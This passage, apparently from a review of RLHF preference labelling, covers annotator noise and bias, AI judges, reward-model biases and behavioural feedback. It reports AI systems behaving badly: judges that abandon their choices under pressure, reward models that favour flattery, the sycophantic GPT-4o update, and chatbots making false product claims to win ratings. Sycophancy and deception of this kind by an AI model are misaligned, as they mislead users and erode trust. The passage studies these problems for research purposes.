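The ratio may be misleading. Prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will have more varied ratings and look inconsistent. Filtering could then remove attentive annotators and keep those who rate everything on a theme as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

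Comparing annotators also fails to reveal a distortion they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains how stressful working conditions could cause one. In an invented example, annotators prefer response A 60% of the time when rested but only 40% of the time when strained, and three quarters of the labels come from strained annotators. The data will show a 45% preference for A, even though the same people prefer A when rested. The paper proposes ways to look for this effect but has no results yet. A developer could start by randomly assigning the same pairs to the beginning or end of annotators' shifts.

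### Whether AI annotators avoid these problems

Developers can also use AI models to label responses. Such models are often called AI judges.

Wu tried a version of the swap on fifteen models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. But unlike the human participants, the models could still see their first answer. When Wu had them give that answer without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim.

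Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median switching rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. A developer who uses AI judges should therefore keep any hint of the preferred answer out of the prompt.

Response order also affects AI judges, but the position they favour depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear overall tendency. The AI annotators in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) favoured the second response. They agreed with human labels 63.03% of the time when the response people had chosen came first, and 69.30% when it came second.

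*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a score from a list and varied the order of the scores. Balancing the order improved agreement with people only when the judge already had a strong position bias. Removing one bias does not guarantee that a judge will agree with people on everything else.

Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play the part of each of their 530 participants. The simulated participants ranked the AI models in broadly the same order as the real participants did. However, they were much less consistent with a real person's individual judgements than that person was, and they had stronger position biases.

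Purchase intention research has produced more encouraging results. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. They gave AI models a description of each product and each respondent's demographic details.

When the researchers asked the models for a number from 1 to 5, the models usually gave 3. The researchers then asked for a short written answer instead and converted it to the scale by measuring how close its meaning was to five reference statements. With this method, the models' average ratings reached 90% of the highest expected correlation with the human ratings. The researchers estimated this maximum by splitting the human respondents into random halves and comparing them. If the halves had a correlation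 of 0.70, for example, the models would have reached 0.63.

Without the demographic details, one model's answers had an even more realistic spread, but the correlation fell to 50% of the maximum. Answers can therefore have a realistic spread and still be poor at showing which products people prefer.

An AI model can match survey answers without matching what people buy. The products were hypothetical, so there were no sales to compare with the answers. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that AI respondents cannot fully capture real conditions such as a limited budget. If people overstate their interest in a new product, an AI model that copies their answers perfectly will overstate it too. Similarly, an AI annotator that agrees with human annotators will reproduce any distortion in their labels.

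### Which findings show noise and which show distortion

If people's answers vary but the average stays the same, the variation is probably noise. If an irrelevant change moves the average, the answers are distorted. Several of the most striking results meet neither condition.

| Finding | Best reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People change their choices after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Noise | There is no evidence that the changes favour a particular kind of response |
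| People give identical responses very different scores (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Noise | The content did not change |
| Rewording a reactor prompt lowers its harm rating (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Distortion, if the prompts are equivalent | The average moved by 15 points |
| AI judges favour a position (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, *Direct Advantage Regression*) | Distortion | Position says nothing about quality |
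| Less consistent annotators see less harm (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Unclear | The measure may penalise careful distinctions |
| 19.91% of similar PRISM pairs have scores at least 15 points apart (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Neither on its own | Many of the responses differed |
| People do not report swapped choices (Wu) | Neither | Nobody judged the same pair twice |
| Priorities do not match simple text measures (Chen and colleagues) | Neither | The measures did not capture what people perceived |

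None of these findings shows that annotators overstate how much better one response is than another. An annotator who exaggerates consistently could pass all of these tests.

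## Which labelling errors change a reward model

An annotator who exaggerates every preference may do a reward model no harm, while one with a mild taste for long answers can reverse its ranking. A short derivation shows why. Suppose that an annotator gives each response a private score and then compares the scores. For a response A, write this stated score as:

s(A) = c + k·v(A) + b(A)

- v(A) is the true value of the response.
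- c is a constant for the prompt, which is positive if the annotator overrates every response to it.
- k is a scale factor, which is above 1 if the annotator exaggerates differences in value.
- b(A) is a bias that depends on a feature that should not count, such as length.

Subtracting the stated score of another response to the same prompt gives:

s(A) − s(B) = k·[v(A) − v(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

Suppose also that the annotator picks A with the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(s(A) − s(B)), and that the reward model learns these probabilities exactly. Its scores for A and B then differ by s(A) − s(B), including any errors in s.

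### Overrating every response

Uniform overstatement does no harm, because the constant c cancels out when two responses are compared. However, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that scores learned only from comparisons offer no reliable cut-off for an acceptable response.

A constant error in the ratings matters when a model learns from absolute ratings. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested systems that combine the scores of several AI judges to predict human ratings. Some simulated annotators rated everything up to 2 points too high or too low, and others compressed the scale. When either distortion affected half of the training data, the predictions explained less than 40% of the variance.

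A developer can avoid most of this problem by comparing one person's ratings for the same prompt. However, the constant that an annotator adds cancels only if the shifted ratings stay within the scale. On a scale from 1 to 100, an annotator who wants to add 20 points to ratings of 70 and 95 can only give 90 and 100, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10.

### Exaggerating every difference

If there is no feature bias, doubling k doubles every lead but doesn't change the ranking. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore get the same response as before.

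Training the language model is different, because it uses the size of the lead. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty. If A leads by 0.4 and λ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of A by about 7. If every lead doubles, the factor rises to about 55. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling every lead, so a developer who tunes the penalty by looking at the results may unknowingly offset the exaggeration.

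If the developer discards the grades, exaggerated wording has no effect, and the scale factor describes only how consistently people choose. A true lead of 0.4 means A wins 60% of comparisons, and doubling the lead raises this to 69%.

If annotators always agree, the labels do not determine the scale of the reward scores. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher, so training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a similar result for graded labels.

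Random errors shrink the differences between rewards. If annotators chose at random for a fifth of their labels, a response that should win 60% of comparisons would win 58%, and its lead in log-odds would fall from 0.4 to 0.32. With enough labels, the reward model would still rank the responses in the same order.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the training labels of a reward model that scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models have to identify the better of two responses. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades reduced the score to 80.4%, and replacing half reduced it to 75.7%. Moving every label one grade, up or down at random, left the score almost unchanged at 84.6%. Because the directions were random, the experiment does not show what happens when annotators all exaggerate, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the shifts as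 systematic.

Averaging out random errors may take more labels than it seems, because annotators who work under the same conditions may make similar errors. In an illustrative calculation from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

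### Exaggerating some differences more than others

If the scale factor varies between prompts, the reward model can rank the responses to every prompt correctly and still get the trade-offs between prompts wrong.

In an invented example, shorter answers raise the true value of cooking advice by 0.3 and lower that of medical advice by 0.2. If both topics are equally common, the average gain is 0.05. But if annotators double every difference in value between medical answers, the reward model will show an average loss of 0.05. Even with careful annotators, getting the trade-off right requires a measure of preference intensity, which Bradley-Terry score differences do not provide.

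Scale factors that vary between annotators can reverse the ranking for a single prompt. Suppose half of the annotators favour B by 0.5 and the other half favour A by 0.4, so that A should win 49% of comparisons. If those who favour A exaggerate their preference by a factor of 3, A wins 57%.

### Favouring a feature

A feature bias can reverse the ranking even when all annotators are alike. In this invented example, a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.4, but annotators give the long one an extra 0.6 for its length:

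- True lead of the long answer: −0.4, so annotators should choose it 40% of the time.
- Stated lead of the long answer: −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time.

Training the language model can make this error much larger. The table shows how often the trained model would give the long answer if the starting model gave each answer half the time.

| Penalty (λ) | Long answers with correct scores | Long answers with biased scores |
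|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 88% |

Small biases can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates that an error which moves a preference rate from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the favoured response's lead. With a penalty of 0.1, that increase would more than triple the odds of that response.

No strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can repair the reversal. If the short answer scores 0 and the long one scores 0.2, any such rescaling will still put the long answer first. A decreasing function would fix this pair, but it would reverse every pair that was already correct.

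This limits how much the simplest calibration of purchase intentions could help, because it only rescales a single number. A developer has to look at the response as well as its score to correct a feature bias. In the example, subtracting 0.6 from the long answer for its length restores the true lead of −0.4.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made this kind of correction without collecting new labels. They estimated the average reward at each answer length and subtracted it from each answer's reward. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better, it removes some of the reward they deserve along with the bias.

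The labels cannot show whether that assumption holds. If annotators choose the long answer 55% of the time, it may be better by 0.2, or it may be worse and annotators may be favouring it for its length.

### When agreement becomes a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a condition for a bias towards agreeing with the user. It considers prompts that suggest a false belief, and divides the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Only pairs with one response of each kind can create a gap in reward between the two groups. The condition uses these mixed pairs as follows:

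1. Find the probability, p, that annotators prefer the agreeing response in each mixed pair.
2. Convert it into the lead that the Bradley-Terry model needs to explain it, which is log[p/(1 − p)].
3. Average the leads, giving more weight to responses that the starting model produces more often.

If the average is above zero, responses that agree get higher rewards on average, and a small amount of training makes the language model agree more often. In the derivation above, this means the bonus for agreement is larger than the scaled value of the correction.

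A small amount of training can reduce agreement even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, for a lead of 0.41, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time, for a lead of −4.6. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average lead is −0.09, so a small amount of training would reduce agreement. Stronger training would increase it, because stronger training depends more on the highest scores.

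The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring response from increasingly large samples, agreement rose on these prompts and fell on the others.

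This is good evidence that a gap in reward predicts how selection changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence about labelling errors, because the experiment measured the scores of finished reward models, not the labels used to train them.

### Biases that the reward model adds

Reward models can also favour features that people do not. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used an AI model to rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority choice with reward models' choices.

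Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, who slightly preferred less of these features. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4% of pairs.

Part of the bias may have come from the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may turn such modest patterns into much stronger preferences. If so, removing the bias from the labels might not remove all of it from the reward model.

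However, some of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 may come from differences in the people or the task. The people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data, and a feature is easier to notice when little else in a pair differs.

To reduce the bias, the researchers added counterexamples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models to still score the original winner higher.

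| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement with people | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between how often reward models and people favoured the feature | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement on structure | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement on sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |

RewardBench scores barely changed. The results for structure and sycophancy got worse because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so training on the counterexamples overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure a bias before training against it. But people's choices are an imperfect standard for sycophancy, and a developer might accept more disagreement with those choices to get a reward model that rewards flattery less.

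### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that one score per response can explain all of an annotator's choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can explain their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an example with four responses in which agreeing responses lead by an average of 0.32 on mixed pairs, but their best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.07 lower on average. When the model fits the choices badly, the reward model may be biased in the opposite direction to the labels.

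The constant must also be the same for both responses. If an annotator overrates only the response that appears first, or only responses that sound confident, the excess does not cancel and acts as a feature bias.

Finally, the formula adds value and bias as if they were separate. A long answer may help someone who is learning a subject and annoy someone who wants a telephone number, so the right adjustment for length depends on the prompt. Subtracting the same amount from every long answer would fix some rankings and reverse others that were correct.

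## Choosing the behaviour to calibrate against

Correcting preference labels requires a standard to compare them against. Juster had purchase records, but developers rarely have an equivalent for AI responses. A user may read an answer and leave no sign of whether it helped, so the developer has to choose among several imperfect criteria.

| Criterion | What it captures | When it arrives | How it can be gamed |
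|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or editing an output | Whether the text was good enough to use, and what the user changed | Seconds to hours | Fluent text that users approve without checking |
| Returning to the service | The value of the whole service, mixed with habit | Days to weeks | Flattery, or conversations that never quite end |
| Paying | Whether the service is worth its price to people who can afford it | Usually monthly | Subscriptions that are hard to cancel |
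| Task success | Whether the result worked | Seconds for a software test, months for a job search | Output that passes the test without solving the problem |
| A rating after the outcome | Satisfaction once the user knows what happened | Hours to months | Excuses for bad outcomes |
| A considered second judgement | What someone still endorses after time to think | Hours to days | Persuasive errors that survive a second reading |

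Ratings after the outcome and second judgements are still statements, but people make them with more information than an annotator has.

Acceptances and edits are plentiful, and each is tied to a particular response. Someone who renews a subscription may have read hundreds of responses that month, and the renewal does not show which of them influenced the decision.

### Accepting, editing and correcting an output

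People often accept AI suggestions without much thought. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants readily kept suggestions they only loosely agreed with, partly because the editor displayed them automatically. One participant said suggestions were "more like a default". *Think Before You Accept* (2026) examined the reasons writers gave for their decisions. Writers accepted a suggested interpretation with only a vague endorsement in 15 cases, and rejected one because they had found a logical flaw in 22 cases. A rejection may therefore provide more information about a response than an acceptance does.

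Accepted suggestions can also differ in value. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which teaching assistants could add AI suggestions to their comments on students' drafts. Students' final drafts tended to be better when the assistants had added more constructive suggestions, but not when they had added more praise. A developer who counted acceptances would have treated both kinds as equally useful. The assistants chose how many suggestions to add, so the link between constructive suggestions and better drafts is only a correlation.

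Edits carry more information because they show what the user wanted instead. A developer can treat an edit as a preference for the new version, as an example to imitate or as a source of reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares these approaches and finds that none is always best, but a combination of them performed best in the two domains tested.

Users also correct AI systems in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model directly on such messages, without preference labels, and reports better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following. According to *UPSHIFT* (2026), this kind of training assumes that users intervene, on average, to get a response they will like more. The assumption can fail in a particular conversation, because the user may be moving on to the next step of the task or may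 have changed goals.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether corrections contain information that a model could not work out alone. They inserted errors into good answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. In cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time for the larger model, so AI labels would have missed much of what the feedback added.

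Users' real corrections are harder to use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to decide which ones should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, which other people asking for a pasta recipe may not want. A label correction fitted to all such messages could penalise good recipes.

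### Clicks and engagement

Meta has trained a reward model entirely on behaviour. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected past ads for which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
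2. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, which gave about 7 million pairs.
3. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these pairs.
4. They trained the language model to write text that scored highly, with a penalty for length.

The reward model identified the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Noise in the click rates may be part of the reason. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each one, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often pick the text with fewer clicks.

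The reward model was still useful. In a ten-week experiment, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate selected ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). They also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

This is good evidence that a reward model trained on behaviour can change behaviour in the real world. It does not show that clicks are better than preference labels, because neither group used a model trained on labels. Clicks were also a substitute for purchases, which were too rare to give a reliable signal. When Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama for too long, its scores kept rising while its text became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model and a small set of human preference labels to help decide when to stop, so they still needed stated preferences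 to check the training on clicks.

A more recent system includes such safeguards in its training objective. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests further changes to a user's image. Its developers trained it to attract clicks, but also to keep its suggestions varied, well formed and possible for that image.

Engagement can also conflict with what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. For each user, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this algorithm chose, and they collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether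 they wanted to see more like them.

Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences therefore had their own bias, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the algorithm had selected half of them.

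### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Each change in the update had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not report how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

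OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the response of a small group of users who tried it and seemed to like it. The user trials relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. A developer who trains a model on one criterion should check the result against another that does not have the same weaknesses.

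OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI models optimised for well-being, argues that such long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal.

### Asking again after the outcome

One way to get longer-term feedback is to wait until people know what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with shopping chatbots. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution can't see which models have it and has to ask the chatbot. If the chatbot falsely says that a model has it, the customer may rate the chatbot highly at the end of the conversation but poorly after the television arrives.

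They trained one chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation and another on judgements made after a simulated purchase. In both cases, an AI model played the customer and compared two conversations. The simulation determined whether the chosen product met the customer's needs without relying on the chatbot's claims. A false claim could therefore raise the customer's expectations but not improve the outcome.

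In one study, 200 participants each talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
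| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. The true value was −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the participant bought nothing. If the participant bought a suitable product, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

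However, the researchers gave participants their requirements, so each purchase had a clear right answer, unlike a conversation about a career or a relationship. Participants also did not have to live with the products they bought.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected second ratings from people using AI systems in their own lives. Their browser extension, BITE, prompted users to rate a conversation soon afterwards. When a user later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a hotel booking, BITE prompted them to rate the conversation again and requested permission to share the relevant browsing history from the time in between.

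Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed.

These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence that people usually trust AI responses too much at first. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and more than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. The questions may have had an effect too, since one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the AI system's agreeable answers.

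### The dispute over behaviour

The case for using behaviour is that people have to give something up when they spend money or time, whereas they can claim to value anything in a survey. They may also find their preferences hard to describe.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what 267 people wrote with what they chose. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Afterwards, they made 13 new choices. All the decisions could affect a real payment.

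An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of their new choices, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the person's written instructions. As few as two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions written by an AI model that had faced the same task worked about as well as the choices, which suggests that people's difficulty in describing their preferences caused much of the gap. People were no better than chance at picking the agent that predicted their choices more accurately.

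The advantage for behaviour was small, and written instructions worked better for about a quarter of people. The test also used people's later choices as the standard, so it cannot show whether those choices were good for them. A preference label is already a choice between options, so it may avoid some of the difficulty of writing instructions.

The case against using behaviour is that people often do things they don't want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it taken away. Refilling a bowl of salad might have been fine.

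Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item on a platform has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves straight to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Once the reflective self has had enough, impulse keeps the user on the platform for an average of p/(1 − p) more items.

In an invented example, each item the reflective self wants is worth 1.6, and the time lost to any item subtracts 1. A wanted item therefore has a net value of 0.6, and an unwanted one has a net value of -1.

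| Content | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 2/3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.0 |
| More worthwhile | 1/2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Much more tempting | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.0 |

Making the content slightly more tempting or slightly more worthwhile lengthens the session from six items to seven, but only more worthwhile content makes the user better off, so session length alone doesn't show whether the user has benefited. If the content becomes much more tempting, the reflective self expects to be worse off for visiting, and the user stops coming. Engagement could therefore rise for a long time before it collapsed.

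Behaviour also depends on the options available. A user may accept a mediocre answer because the AI system offered nothing better.

Part of this dispute is about values. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, and no behavioural data could prove that view right. But a developer can find out whether people regret a choice, what they knew when they made it and whether they had alternatives. Returning a product after learning that it lacks a necessary feature is strong evidence that the advice was bad, whereas clicking on an eye-catching suggestion is weak evidence of anything beyond curiosity. For most AI responses, task success and ratings given after the outcome are therefore better criteria, when available, than clicks, acceptances or time spent.

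### When behaviour is the wrong standard

Even a good measure of behaviour may be the wrong target for some labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a population prefers, and its last column extends Coyne's argument to calibration.

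| Role | Who should annotate | How to combine answers | What to calibrate against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | A single verdict is usually enough | The developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A single verdict is usually enough | Expert checks or known outcomes |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Keep the share on each side | Considered answers or suitable behaviour |
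| Authority | A random, representative group | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point | Nothing outside the group's decision |

OpenAI's researchers said that their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, aligned the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A gap between such labels and what users do may be deliberate, as with the coding instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference.

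Calibration would do more damage to labels based on authority. Suppose a representative group decides that an AI system should not imitate a romantic partner, but users spend more time with systems that do. Adjusting the group's labels to fit this behaviour would overrule the people whose decision was supposed to count. A developer could still check that the group's members understood the question.

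Coyne points out that annotators often can't tell which role they have. An instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could refer to company policy, community standards or the annotator's own view. The resulting labels will mix these standards, and no single criterion suits them all. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate qualities and choosing the right role for each. For a recipe, a developer could calibrate the clarity labels against whether people managed to cook the dish, and leave the safety policy labels unchanged.

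### Linking statements to actions

Juster's survey answers and purchase records came from the same households, but preference labels and user behaviour usually come from different people. Any difference between the labellers and the users can then look like an error in the labels.

In an invented example, 70% of beginners and 20% of experts say they prefer a long answer, and everyone acts as they say. If 80% of annotators are beginners, annotators will choose the long answer 60% of the time. If only half of users are beginners, users will choose it 45% of the time. This 15-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of beginners and experts, but the developer may conclude that annotators overrate long answers.

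The most direct solution is to collect the stated preference and the behaviour from the same person. PRISM records each participant's stated priorities and ratings, but participants gave up nothing by rating, so the dataset links one kind of statement to another. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the ratings revealed preferences. Ellis and Huang linked instructions to choices with real payments, and Liang and colleagues linked ratings to a decision to keep or return a product. Such experiments are cheap and give complete records, but the decisions are artificial.

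BITE follows people in ordinary life, but its samples are small and its records have gaps. Some participants also used AI systems on their phones, which the extension could not record. People who agree to share their browsing history may differ from those who refuse, so a developer should compare the two groups where possible.

Another design links labels and behaviour through the responses instead of the people. Preference labels compare two responses, but a user normally sees only one. A developer could therefore work as follows:

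1. Generate two responses to each of many common requests.
2. Randomly show each user one of them.
3. Record a criterion such as whether the user completed the task.
4. Ask annotators to compare the same two responses without seeing the results.

Random assignment matters because different responses would otherwise reach different kinds of users. Meta's data were collected in nearly this way, but its system favoured texts that performed well, so two versions of an ad may have had different audiences.

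A developer may have too few users to detect a small difference between two responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 124,000 users for each response. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer users, and a calibration can pool data from many pairs of responses without detecting a difference within each pair.

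Linking through responses does not remove the difference between annotators and users. A developer can recruit annotators who resemble users, or give more weight to those from underrepresented groups. In the example above, giving beginners and experts equal weight would bring the annotators' figure down to 45% and remove the false gap. But this works only for characteristics the developer has recorded, and an annotator who matches a user in age and expertise still does not have that user's problem to solve.

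## Measuring how much better one response is

A simple choice between two responses doesn't show how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response almost every time in both pairs. If they did so 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would score the better response 4.6 points higher in each pair.

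Most datasets contain even less information than this, because they include only one comparison of any two responses. A single choice of A could come from a 99% preference or a 55% preference, and the reward model has to estimate the strength of the preference from similar pairs.

A label that records only which response is better leaves out how much better it is, which matters when improving one answer makes another worse. Suppose model A fixes a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units, while model B makes improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is far more valuable.

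### Why choices cannot settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only such choices can always find the model a developer would most prefer. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt, and the second model is better on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore prefer different models.
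3. Both developers would give exactly the same labels.
4. An algorithm that sees only the labels must pick the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

Collecting more choices would not help, because the two developers would agree on all of them.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can be guaranteed to pick the right model, but one could still do so most of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply when one model is better on every prompt. But trade-offs between prompts seem common. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with direct preference optimisation and tracked 100 held-out pairs, the loss rose above its starting value on 27% of them.

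The theorem covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu (2025) proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator could then say that fixing the medical error matters more than fixing the spelling, without putting a number on either. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that, under reasonable assumptions, such answers are enough to determine the relative sizes of all the differences. Chittepu's method produced better text than methods based on fixed margins, but the labels came from existing scores or an AI annotator, so it is unclear how well people can make these comparisons.

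### Graded labels

The easiest way to measure how strongly a labeler prefers a response is to offer grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". The developer then has to decide how much each grade should count.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected preferences on a four-point scale and added a margin, m, to the usual loss:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

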